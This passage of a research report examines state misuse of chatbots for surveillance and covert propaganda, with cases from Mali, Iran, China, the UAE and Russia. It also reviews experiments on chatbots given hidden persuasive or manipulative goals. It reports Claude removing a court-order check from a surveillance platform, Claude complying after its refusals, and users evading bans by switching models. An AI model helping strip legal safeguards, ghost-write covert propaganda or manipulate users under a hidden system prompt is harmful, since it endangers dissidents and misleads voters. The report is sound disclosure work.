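The largest system in the report is Lakana 360, which can monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. Mali is under military rule, and the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented its security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, built the platform for the state intelligence service, using Claude for most of the engineering.

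Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag anyone who uses encryption, infer secret meetings from phone data and match people against the national biometric registry. Claude helped to build the software but did not analyse the people in it. An officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a separate language model, which runs on the service's own computers.

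Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes dossiers, and the platform can keep the data indefinitely. When police must ask a phone company for records, an employee there can insist on seeing the order. A platform that takes data from every network bypasses that employee, so the legal check has to be in the software, where a programmer can switch it off without the public or even a judge finding out.

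A second Iranian unit, based in the city of Qom, also used Claude mainly for programming. Its best-known product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users. Other tools identified the owners of phone numbers and anonymous users of a messaging service. The two Iranian units shared no code or staff, but both fed data into a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file held their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". The first unit had Claude build a web interface for Arman.

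Another Iranian user had Claude design parts of a system that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers. The system could show that a particular driver and phone were in the same place, such as near a demonstration.

### How certain the attributions are

Anthropic works out who is behind an account from the account's activity, technical traces and what its users reveal about themselves. In the religious affairs case, one user mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. The company states how confident it is in only some of its conclusions.

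| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two Iranian units (16 accounts) | Units associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies | High |
| Chinese news briefings | A contractor with government clients | Medium |
| Recruitment in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
| Lakana 360 in Mali | A consultant working with state intelligence | "Likely", with no level |
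| Religious affairs desk | A Chinese intelligence operation aligned with the government | No level |
| Police-linked work, including the 10 names | A cyber police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau | No level |
| Profiling in Iran and the Gulf | S2T, or someone acting for it | No level |

The low rating for the Syrian case applies only to whether the operator was a contractor or a state security agency acting directly. Anthropic is more confident that the work served the Chinese government's aims. The S2T case has some outside support. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described the company's products from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files, and the capabilities it listed closely match what Anthropic saw.

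### Uneven refusals

Claude refused some of this work. It declined requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake identities in the Syrian operation. It refused explicit profiling and propaganda requests from the Iranian units, but wrote many of their surveillance tools. It first refused to produce the police academy student's report, but later generated the guidance that named 10 people. In another of the police-linked cases, it complied over many sessions without any safeguard stopping it. Anthropic acknowledges that its protections did not work consistently and says it is using the findings to train its models.

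Engineering requests are especially hard to judge because they often look ordinary. A web page for managing files on dissidents needs much the same code as one for managing hospital patients, so a model that sees only the code has little basis for refusing.

ChatGPT has the same problem as Claude. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT, which gave substantive help with 33. The requests covered camera networks, profiles of individuals and monitoring software, and some described covert or political uses.

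That 60% rate applies only to Hussain's own list, which was not a representative sample of what people ask. The study covered one chatbot between March and May 2026, with a single attempt at each plain request. OpenAI did not disclose which model version was answering, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. One person coded each answer as help or no help, so a vague outline counted the same as working software. Some of the requests, such as a design for facial recognition across many cameras, also have legitimate uses. Hussain did not compare the answers with web search results, and agrees that much of the material is probably available in scattered form. The results show that ChatGPT often helped when asked directly, but they do not measure how much more a security service could do with it.

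### Why errors may not deter a state

Rare targets are as serious a problem for a government scanning a population as they are for OpenAI when it scans for violent users. Suppose a state screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are doing what it is looking for. Its model detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 95 people and wrongly flags 9,999, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right.

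A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. A dossier that the same model writes from the same posts is not an independent check. If the model misclassified a joke as a threat when it scored the posts, it will probably repeat the mistake in the dossier, where the claim may look better supported than it is.

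A government has more reason to care about these errors if they have consequences for it. After a single check, there are about 105 wrong flags for each right one. If the state acts on every flag, it gains overall only if finding one real target benefits it more than about 105 mistakes harm it. Courts that award damages, newspapers that report wrongful arrests and voters who object all increase that harm. Without them, a mistake may waste no more than an officer's afternoon, while the innocent person may lose a job or spend weeks in a cell. A government that wants people to be afraid may even benefit from mistakes, since neighbours who hear of an arbitrary arrest will be more careful about what they say.

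States have acted on weak evidence of this kind before. According to research cited by Hussain, officials in China sometimes intervened on the basis of uncertain, probabilistic results from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that links identity records to signs of supposed social instability.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user with likely ties to the Chinese government who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for an early-warning system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to detect travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Because the proposal did not define "high-risk", a traveller placed in that category would have no way to prove that they did not belong there, and nobody could measure the system's error rate. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had built the system.

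### Cheaper surveillance and wider surveillance

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing who governments target. "They're effectively automating parts of the job," he said of the officials and contractors involved. The cases mostly support his claim about targets, since nearly all the operators pursued groups their governments had persecuted for years, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners and opponents of the Iranian regime.

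But even if a state targets the same groups, it can watch many more of the people in them. An office with time for 20 files a month will probably spend it on cardinals and exiled politicians, while one that produces thousands can also cover a college instructor. The Insider argues that the main change in China is the move from storing information to processing it. State bodies used to collect more video and text than they could analyse, and models now let them search it for patterns. On this view, people who were protected because nobody had time to watch them lose that protection.

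Lower costs may also let states adopt surveillance systems they could not previously afford. Hussain thinks a skilled surveillance engineer would gain little from a chatbot, but a state with limited technical capacity could gain a lot. The best evidence for this is Mali, where one consultant built a platform that would normally need a team of engineers. The platform also goes further than Klein's description suggests, because it covers every mobile network and so gathers data on people the government has never suspected of anything.

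Russia's experience shows that monitoring people can remain difficult even when AI models are cheap. The FSB, the domestic security service, commissioned a system called Pauk ("spider") to read Russian and foreign media, identify activists and forecast protests. The contractor, an IT company in Kazan, failed to build a stable service that could connect public news with the agency's closed network. The Insider also reports that only about 7% of Russia's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI in May 2026.

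A state also needs people to act on what a model finds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links one ChatGPT user to Chinese law enforcement. The user described a programme against government critics that used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, and claimed that it still had 300 operators in a single province. Officers can question only a limited number of people, so some of the 10,000 flags in the earlier example would stay in a database. Those records could still harm people later if a new official went through them or a travel office began to consult them.

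Klein's claim about which groups governments target is therefore compatible with the prediction that governments will monitor more people. The cases support Klein's claim, but they cannot show how many more people governments now monitor, because Anthropic has no count of the files these offices kept before they used Claude.

### What cases chosen by companies cannot show

Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel it has found and writes that they "aren't typical misuse", so readers cannot use them to estimate how common state surveillance with chatbots is or which country does the most of it. The company sees only its own services, and only what its investigators recognise as a violation. A report about banned accounts would omit a government whose use of Claude complied with its contract, however intrusive that use was.

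The same limits make it hard to see a trend. The individuals in OpenAI's 2025 cases mostly asked for help with designs and sales material. One wanted to promote a "probe" for scanning social media for religious and political content, but did not use ChatGPT to do the scanning. OpenAI called its findings a "limited snapshot" and considered them more consistent with individual use than with adoption by institutions. A year later Anthropic described daily reports, shared manuals and a national platform. Governments may well have gone from trying chatbots to relying on them, but the contrast could also be due to chance, since each company chose its own examples. In June 2026 OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) again reported users, probably in China, who wanted help designing monitoring systems.

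Companies also have their own interests in these stories. OpenAI opened its 2025 account by recalling its advice to the US government and arguing for "democratic AI" over China's version. Reports about foreign governments support that argument better than reports about American agencies would. This may affect which cases the public hears about, though it is no reason to think the cases are false.

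Outsiders cannot inspect the accounts, but other sources sometimes corroborate a company's findings. For example, Anthropic found Chinese cyber police tracking "Teacher Li", an exile whose X account circulates protest footage from China. Months earlier, a ChatGPT user had described a Chinese police campaign to harass the same account, and OpenAI found hostile posts that fitted the description. Most of the people in Anthropic's report have no such second source for their cases, and the public does not know whether anyone questioned, arrested or threatened them.

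### Moving to other models

A ban ends a user's access to one company's models, but it may not end the surveillance. In Mali, Lakana 360 was still running after Anthropic banned the consultant, and Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not disable it. According to Axios, the government ultimately deployed the platform locally with other models. Anthropic does not say when this happened, but its description suggests that the platform was designed to run on local models anyway, so the intelligence service may not have had to replace anything when the ban came. The ban did stop the consultant from using Claude to repair the platform or add features.

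Klein told Axios that other users had switched to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. The user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement seems to have had alternatives from the start. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. In a monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm the claim.

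Open-weight models may do the work less well, and a security service has to supply the hardware and staff to run them. But sorting posts and filling in templates do not require the most capable model, as the Claude cases showed. Once a service runs the model itself, no developer can refuse its requests, close its account or describe its work in a threat report.

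## State propaganda written with chatbots under false identities

An influence operation needs a message, text that conveys it, and an apparent author. A chatbot mainly supplies the text. The operators usually settle the message beforehand, in a doctrine file or a list of talking points, and paste it into the chatbot with instructions on language, length and tone. They then publish the result under a false name.

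In a Kenyan case that Anthropic uncovered, one user gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude returned batches of 50 tweets meant to read like ordinary citizens' comments. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user also had Claude write tweets for retail brands in the same way. Anthropic thinks the political posts plausibly served the ruling coalition, but it found no evidence that the government was involved.

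Operators also try to hide that a machine wrote the text. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a user, probably in Russia, who sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes. A Ghanaian news site published one of this user's articles with the dashes removed, which left a garbled sentence.

Hiding who sponsored an article matters more than hiding that a chatbot wrote it. When an embassy praises its own government's policy in Africa, readers can discount the praise because they know who wants them to believe it. They can't do that if the same words appear under the name of an independent scholar. The Russian user's articles often carried the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. The byline appeared on 53 articles. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or Norway's research database, and the author's photograph matched one on a St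 Petersburg law student's profile.

Propaganda published under a false identity can consist of true statements copied from elsewhere. A fake news site aimed at Malaysia republished articles from outlets such as China's Xinhua and Russia's Sputnik without crediting them, so the articles passed for independent Malaysian reporting. A fact-checker who looked only at the claims could miss the deception. An institute can disguise the source of a text just as a byline can. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts from Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

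### The operation linked to the UAE

Anthropic links one operation with high confidence to government officials in the United Arab Emirates. The operation mainly targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, a Sunni Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928. It also dealt with Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. UN experts and others have accused the UAE of backing the RSF, which it denies. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) notes that a UN fact-finding mission had just described how recruiters and private entities in several countries, including the UAE, helped supply the RSF with personnel and weapons.

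A single user ran the operation and had Claude play a persona called "Deadshot" on the user's own platform. In hundreds of sessions, a master doctrine file gave Claude the mission to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The user paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts to spread the material. An internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics that blamed the Sudanese Brotherhood for instability in the region.

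The user also set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports written for the state. Claude helped to compile personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, and dossiers on UN special rapporteurs (independent experts) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

The user also took the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and ghost-wrote complete speeches for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. As the user had instructed, neither speech mentioned the UAE. Delegates would have believed they were hearing independent witnesses from Sudan.

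Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of whether anyone delivered the speeches. It says in its description of the case that it cannot confirm that the testimony or the files reached their intended audiences. But its summary of trends refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The first account is safer to rely on until someone compares the drafts with the speeches given at the council. Anthropic does not say whether the two speakers knew who was behind the text.

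Outsiders also have to take the attribution largely on trust. The doctrine file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients, but a contractor could have written that without their knowledge. Press coverage, such as Sergie's *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (2026), repeats the company's findings without independently confirming them. Anthropic's account is somewhat more credible because the disclosure could embarrass one of its own investors. The Abu Dhabi firm MGX holds a stake in the company, probably a small one, as Biddle reported in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026).

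### A smear campaign in Japan

The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement mainly wanted a plan for discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. In mid-October 2025 the user proposed to attack her with negative comments, accusations of far-right leanings and complaints about the cost of living. The user also planned emails to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents upset by her views on immigration, and meant to use anger over American tariffs to draw attention away from China.

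After ChatGPT's refusal, the user returned at the end of the month and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI then found on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, alongside memes that its models had apparently not made. The most popular meme on Pixiv had only 108 views, and none of the videos OpenAI found on YouTube had reached ten. The audience may have been somewhat larger, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

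Low view counts are less reassuring when the aim is to harass someone. The same user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who is still alive. The user also described thousands of abusive complaints meant to get X to restrict the account of another critic, Hui Bo. X had restricted Hui's account when OpenAI checked, but OpenAI could not confirm why.

### Copy for Russian state media

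Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users supplied material to Russian state media, which already had an audience. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti published the articles. Other outlets repeated them, so a reader who looked for a second source would find one that relied on the same articles. The former editor also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

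A contractor used Claude to write in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. In another case, an employee of a state-owned outlet produced captions, tickers and voiceover scripts from newswires and from material issued by Russia's defence ministry and foreign intelligence service. In one Russian state-media case, Claude flagged claims as unverified and the user told it to drop the caveats.

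The Russian state funds RT and Sputnik, and their audiences can find that out. The "independent" channel used a false identity, as did the outlets that repeated the claims as if they had reported them separately.

### How far the operations spread

Both companies rate influence operations on a six-point scale that Nimmo (2020) proposed in *The Breakout Scale*. Outsiders seldom know what an operation was meant to achieve, and they can rarely separate its effect on opinion from the effects of everything else people see and hear. But researchers can observe whether a message reaches a community, which it must do before it can change minds there. Nimmo therefore looks for "breakouts", moments when a message spreads from the community where the operators planted it to a new one.

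In the table, OpenAI rated the Rybar, "Dr Godsin" and Argentine operations, and Anthropic rated the rest. Several had no proven state sponsor.

| Category | What it requires | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | Pro-government tweets in Kenya |
| 2 | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency; a Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia; an Iranian opposition group in exile |
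| 3 | Breakouts on several platforms | The UAE-linked operation; three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies; fake news for a Bangladeshi opposition party; Russia's Rybar network (top of the category) |
| 4 | Pickup by mainstream media | Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic; the "Dr Godsin" articles in Africa and a campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina (both at the low end) |
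| 5 | Repetition by a celebrity or politician | None |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

Neither the campaign against Takaichi nor the Russian state-media accounts received a rating. For the Russian accounts, Anthropic matched Claude's text to published items ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

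Anthropic's Category 3 ratings for the UAE-linked operation and the Bangladeshi case look too high on the evidence it has published. It rated the UAE-linked operation Category 3 because the activity ran on several social media platforms, but Nimmo also requires the message to break out on those platforms. Without that, an operation belongs in Category 2. The Bangladeshi rating has the same problem, since Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the channels and profiles that carried them.

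The scale itself is a poor fit for other operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns meant to go viral but misses those that don't need a wide audience. Testimony at the UN, for example, has to convince only the people in the room. The Iranian opposition group had Claude study some 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat with the activist's contacts in his name. The operation was rated Category 2, although deception by someone posing as a trusted friend could be dangerous for a person inside Iran.

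A high rating also does not prove that an operation had any effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done otherwise. Neither company has made such a comparison. For the Human Rights Council speeches, this would require estimating how delegates would have acted without them, which may be impossible.

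### Cheap text and scarce audiences

The most direct evidence on what determines a post's reach comes from accounts linked to Rybar. OpenAI found that a single prompt had produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on six different X accounts. The most popular drew over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular drew 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that an account's size probably mattered more than the use of AI.

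The numbers support this. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views, which is only three or four times as many views per follower. The comparison shows that equally fluent text can reach many people or almost none, but because ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, it cannot show whether a human writer would have done better or worse.

The French agency's fake news sites also show that publishing many articles does not by itself attract much response. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. A person who knew all 20 languages and rewrote five articles each working day would have needed about eight years to produce that many, and Claude saved the agency most of that labour.

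These cases may make AI-written propaganda look weaker than it is. Anthropic sees an operation while its users are still preparing material. It banned several before they could build an audience, so nobody knows how they would have fared with more time.

The labour saved by using AI is most useful to operators who already have an audience, such as radio stations. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking coordinator used Claude to help run a daily content operation through Radio Lengo Songo, a station created by the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Claude did much of the editorial and personnel work. It drafted scripts that sounded like the work of local journalists, wrote employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to dismiss after the coordinator had scored their articles.

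The user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments, a poor result for the work of hundreds of people. An operator whose software writes the posts can tolerate a much lower success rate, as long as the accounts survive. AI can also help them survive. The Turkish firm used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts and made each one behave like a normal user for a while before it posted propaganda.

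Accounts with real followers are harder to create, so some operators try to use other people's. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas that encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the United States. The "Dr Godsin" articles similarly relied on newspapers to reach readers. The operation's largest known Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, but the editors who published the articles gave them a much wider readership. OpenAI searched the University of Bergen's library catalogue for the author's name, a check that any of those editors could have made.

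## How far a chatbot with an assigned aim can change opinions

Many of the influence operations that used Claude and ChatGPT struggled to find an audience, but a company that runs a popular chatbot already has one. It could add a line to the hidden system prompt telling the chatbot to favour one candidate or policy, perhaps on a government's orders. The effect would depend on how far the chatbot moved each person's opinion, how long the change lasted and how many people it reached. Researchers have measured the change per person in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. They have less evidence on how long it lasts, and because the participants were paid, it is hard to tell how many people would have such conversations in ordinary life.

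### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments follow the same steps. Researchers ask people for their opinion, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side or to a control group that has no such conversation. Afterwards everyone answers the same question again. If the chatbot group then averages 54 and the control group 50, the effect is 4 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so the researchers can attribute the effect to the conversation. Some researchers contact participants again about a month later to see how much of the effect remains.

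The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what the control group does. If its members watch a video about something else, the effect includes everything in the conversation, even arguments that people could have read in a leaflet. If they read one-sided arguments on a card, the effect includes only what the chatbot adds to such arguments.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of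 the candidates and could search the web.

The researchers told participants that the chatbot was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards, so the experiment resembles a case where a chatbot's controller has a hidden aim. Nature Asia (2025) reports instead that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, but the study's own supplement is the better authority.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. A pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards him. The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. One likely reason for the gap is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and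 Harris. The effects also reached double digits in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most voters probably knew less about.

The American experiment had no neutral control group, since every chatbot argued for someone. Changes between people's first and second answers could have come partly from simply discussing politics. But the two chatbots moved people in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if their instructions had no effect.

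In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the political scientists Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the subject. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes. The average effect on their opinions was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

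The researchers varied how they built and instructed the chatbots, and used a model with web access to check the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The table shows how each change affected persuasion and the share of claims rated accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
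|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher in larger models with the same post-training |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking each reply by predicted persuasiveness (open-weight models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
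| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Giving the chatbot personal details about the user | +0.4 | – |

To pick replies, the researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o on some 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the user's mind most. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government or party could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's help. The method added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average.

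In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving chatbots personal details about the user made them surprisingly little more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots only the user's opening opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A company with a year of someone's conversations knows far more, and the experiments did not test how persuasive a chatbot could be with that information.

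The two studies had different results on whether conversation makes a chatbot more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage in messages that drew people into an exchange. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. The second result deserves more weight because it comes from a very large sample, though it may not hold for every way of making a message interactive.

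*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with political advertising in two experiments with a total of 19,145 Americans. Participants considered either a $15 minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees. Some talked with one of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, while the control group mostly watched an unrelated video. On college fees, the chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. These figures are changes in the share of people in favour, so they can't be compared directly with the average shifts on a scale that Lin and colleagues report.

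The comparison with advertising has weaknesses. The advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words across a seven-turn conversation, so some of the chatbot's advantage may come from having more time. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. This gave 5.9 percentage points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. They measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so they could not tell whether either effect lasted.

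In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, after subtracting changes in the control group. The models almost never refused the task. In the one exception, Claude discussed both sides instead. The newest models in any of these experiments date from November 2025, and later ones may persuade more people, particularly if their post-training happens to make them more persuasive.

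### When the user only wants information

Few people open a chatbot to debate an opponent, and Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a more ordinary use in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to use a version of GPT-3.5 to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Text hidden from participants gave the chatbot a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. About 81% of the participants' opening messages just asked what the topic was.

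The chatbots' slant shifted people's opinions even when it contradicted their party's usual position. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative topics than Democrats who used the neutral one. In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four public services and discussed their plan with the chatbot. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points.

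About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, yet the chatbot seemed to influence them as much as those who didn't. The groups were too small to rule out that recognising the slant gave modest protection. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly changed their opinions less in some comparisons, but they may also have differed in other ways.

On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the openly liberal instructions had no further effect. Whoever controls a chatbot might therefore get some of the shift they want without giving it any instruction. An investigator who compared a suspect chatbot with a "neutral" one could also underestimate the suspect chatbot's slant.

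*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies in which Google DeepMind researchers tested whether a chatbot would manipulate people without being told to. The studies used Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They covered public policy, investments and food supplements. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to use tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. A second had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. The control group read cards that argued for one side.

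On public policy, the chatbot instructed to manipulate users used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the version without those instructions. Both changed more opinions than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion, and attacks on an out-group with larger ones. These are correlations, and a chatbot may have appealed to fear because a user was already resisting.

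A controller may therefore gain little from writing incriminating instructions. A system prompt that just names the preferred outcome could work about as well and would look more innocent to an investigator.

The chatbots' effects varied considerably by subject and country. They were strongest on investment choices and weakest on supplements, where people found the chatbots repetitive and the cards were unusually persuasive. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an experiment on British voters is a poor guide to how far a chatbot could change opinions in India.

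### Why facts persuade, and how true ones can mislead

Much of these chatbots' persuasive effect seems to come from factual claims. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The chatbot that argued for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not. The difference was less clear for the chatbot that argued for his Liberal rival, Mark Carney. On the preference scale, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, removing facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland.

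Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and estimated that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A new, relevant fact gives a person a good reason to reconsider, and a chatbot can produce one that answers the user's latest objection within seconds. The number of claims may also make a weak case look strong, because someone who receives 25 in nine minutes can't check many of them. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

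Accurate facts can also have this effect. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large set of accurate and balanced facts about American elections lastingly increased Republicans' confidence in the elections of 2020 and 2024, which earlier attempts to correct their beliefs had failed to do.

Chen and colleagues found, however, that telling a model to use information does not always make it more persuasive. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. In their conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, was strongly associated with it, though a chatbot may suggest a petition because the user has already been persuaded. Chen and colleagues also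 suspect that forbidding a model to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, makes its answers worse in other ways. Facts probably matter, but how much depends on the model.

Pressing a chatbot for more facts tends to make it less accurate, probably because it runs out of well-supported facts and turns to doubtful ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Such a chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, of which nearly 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made fewer than one inaccurate claim per conversation.

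The errors do not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes truthful and lying chatbots as equally persuasive. A chatbot's false claims would therefore do little to help or hurt its controller, whether the controller ordered them or the chatbot made them up on its own.

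Telling a chatbot to stick to the facts doesn't ensure accuracy. Lin and colleagues gave their chatbots this instruction, yet claims for Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than claims for Harris on a 100-point scale. The same gap appeared when they had 12 other models write opening replies. A model again scored the claims, but a panel with almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed, on average, with each of the 80 ratings it reviewed.

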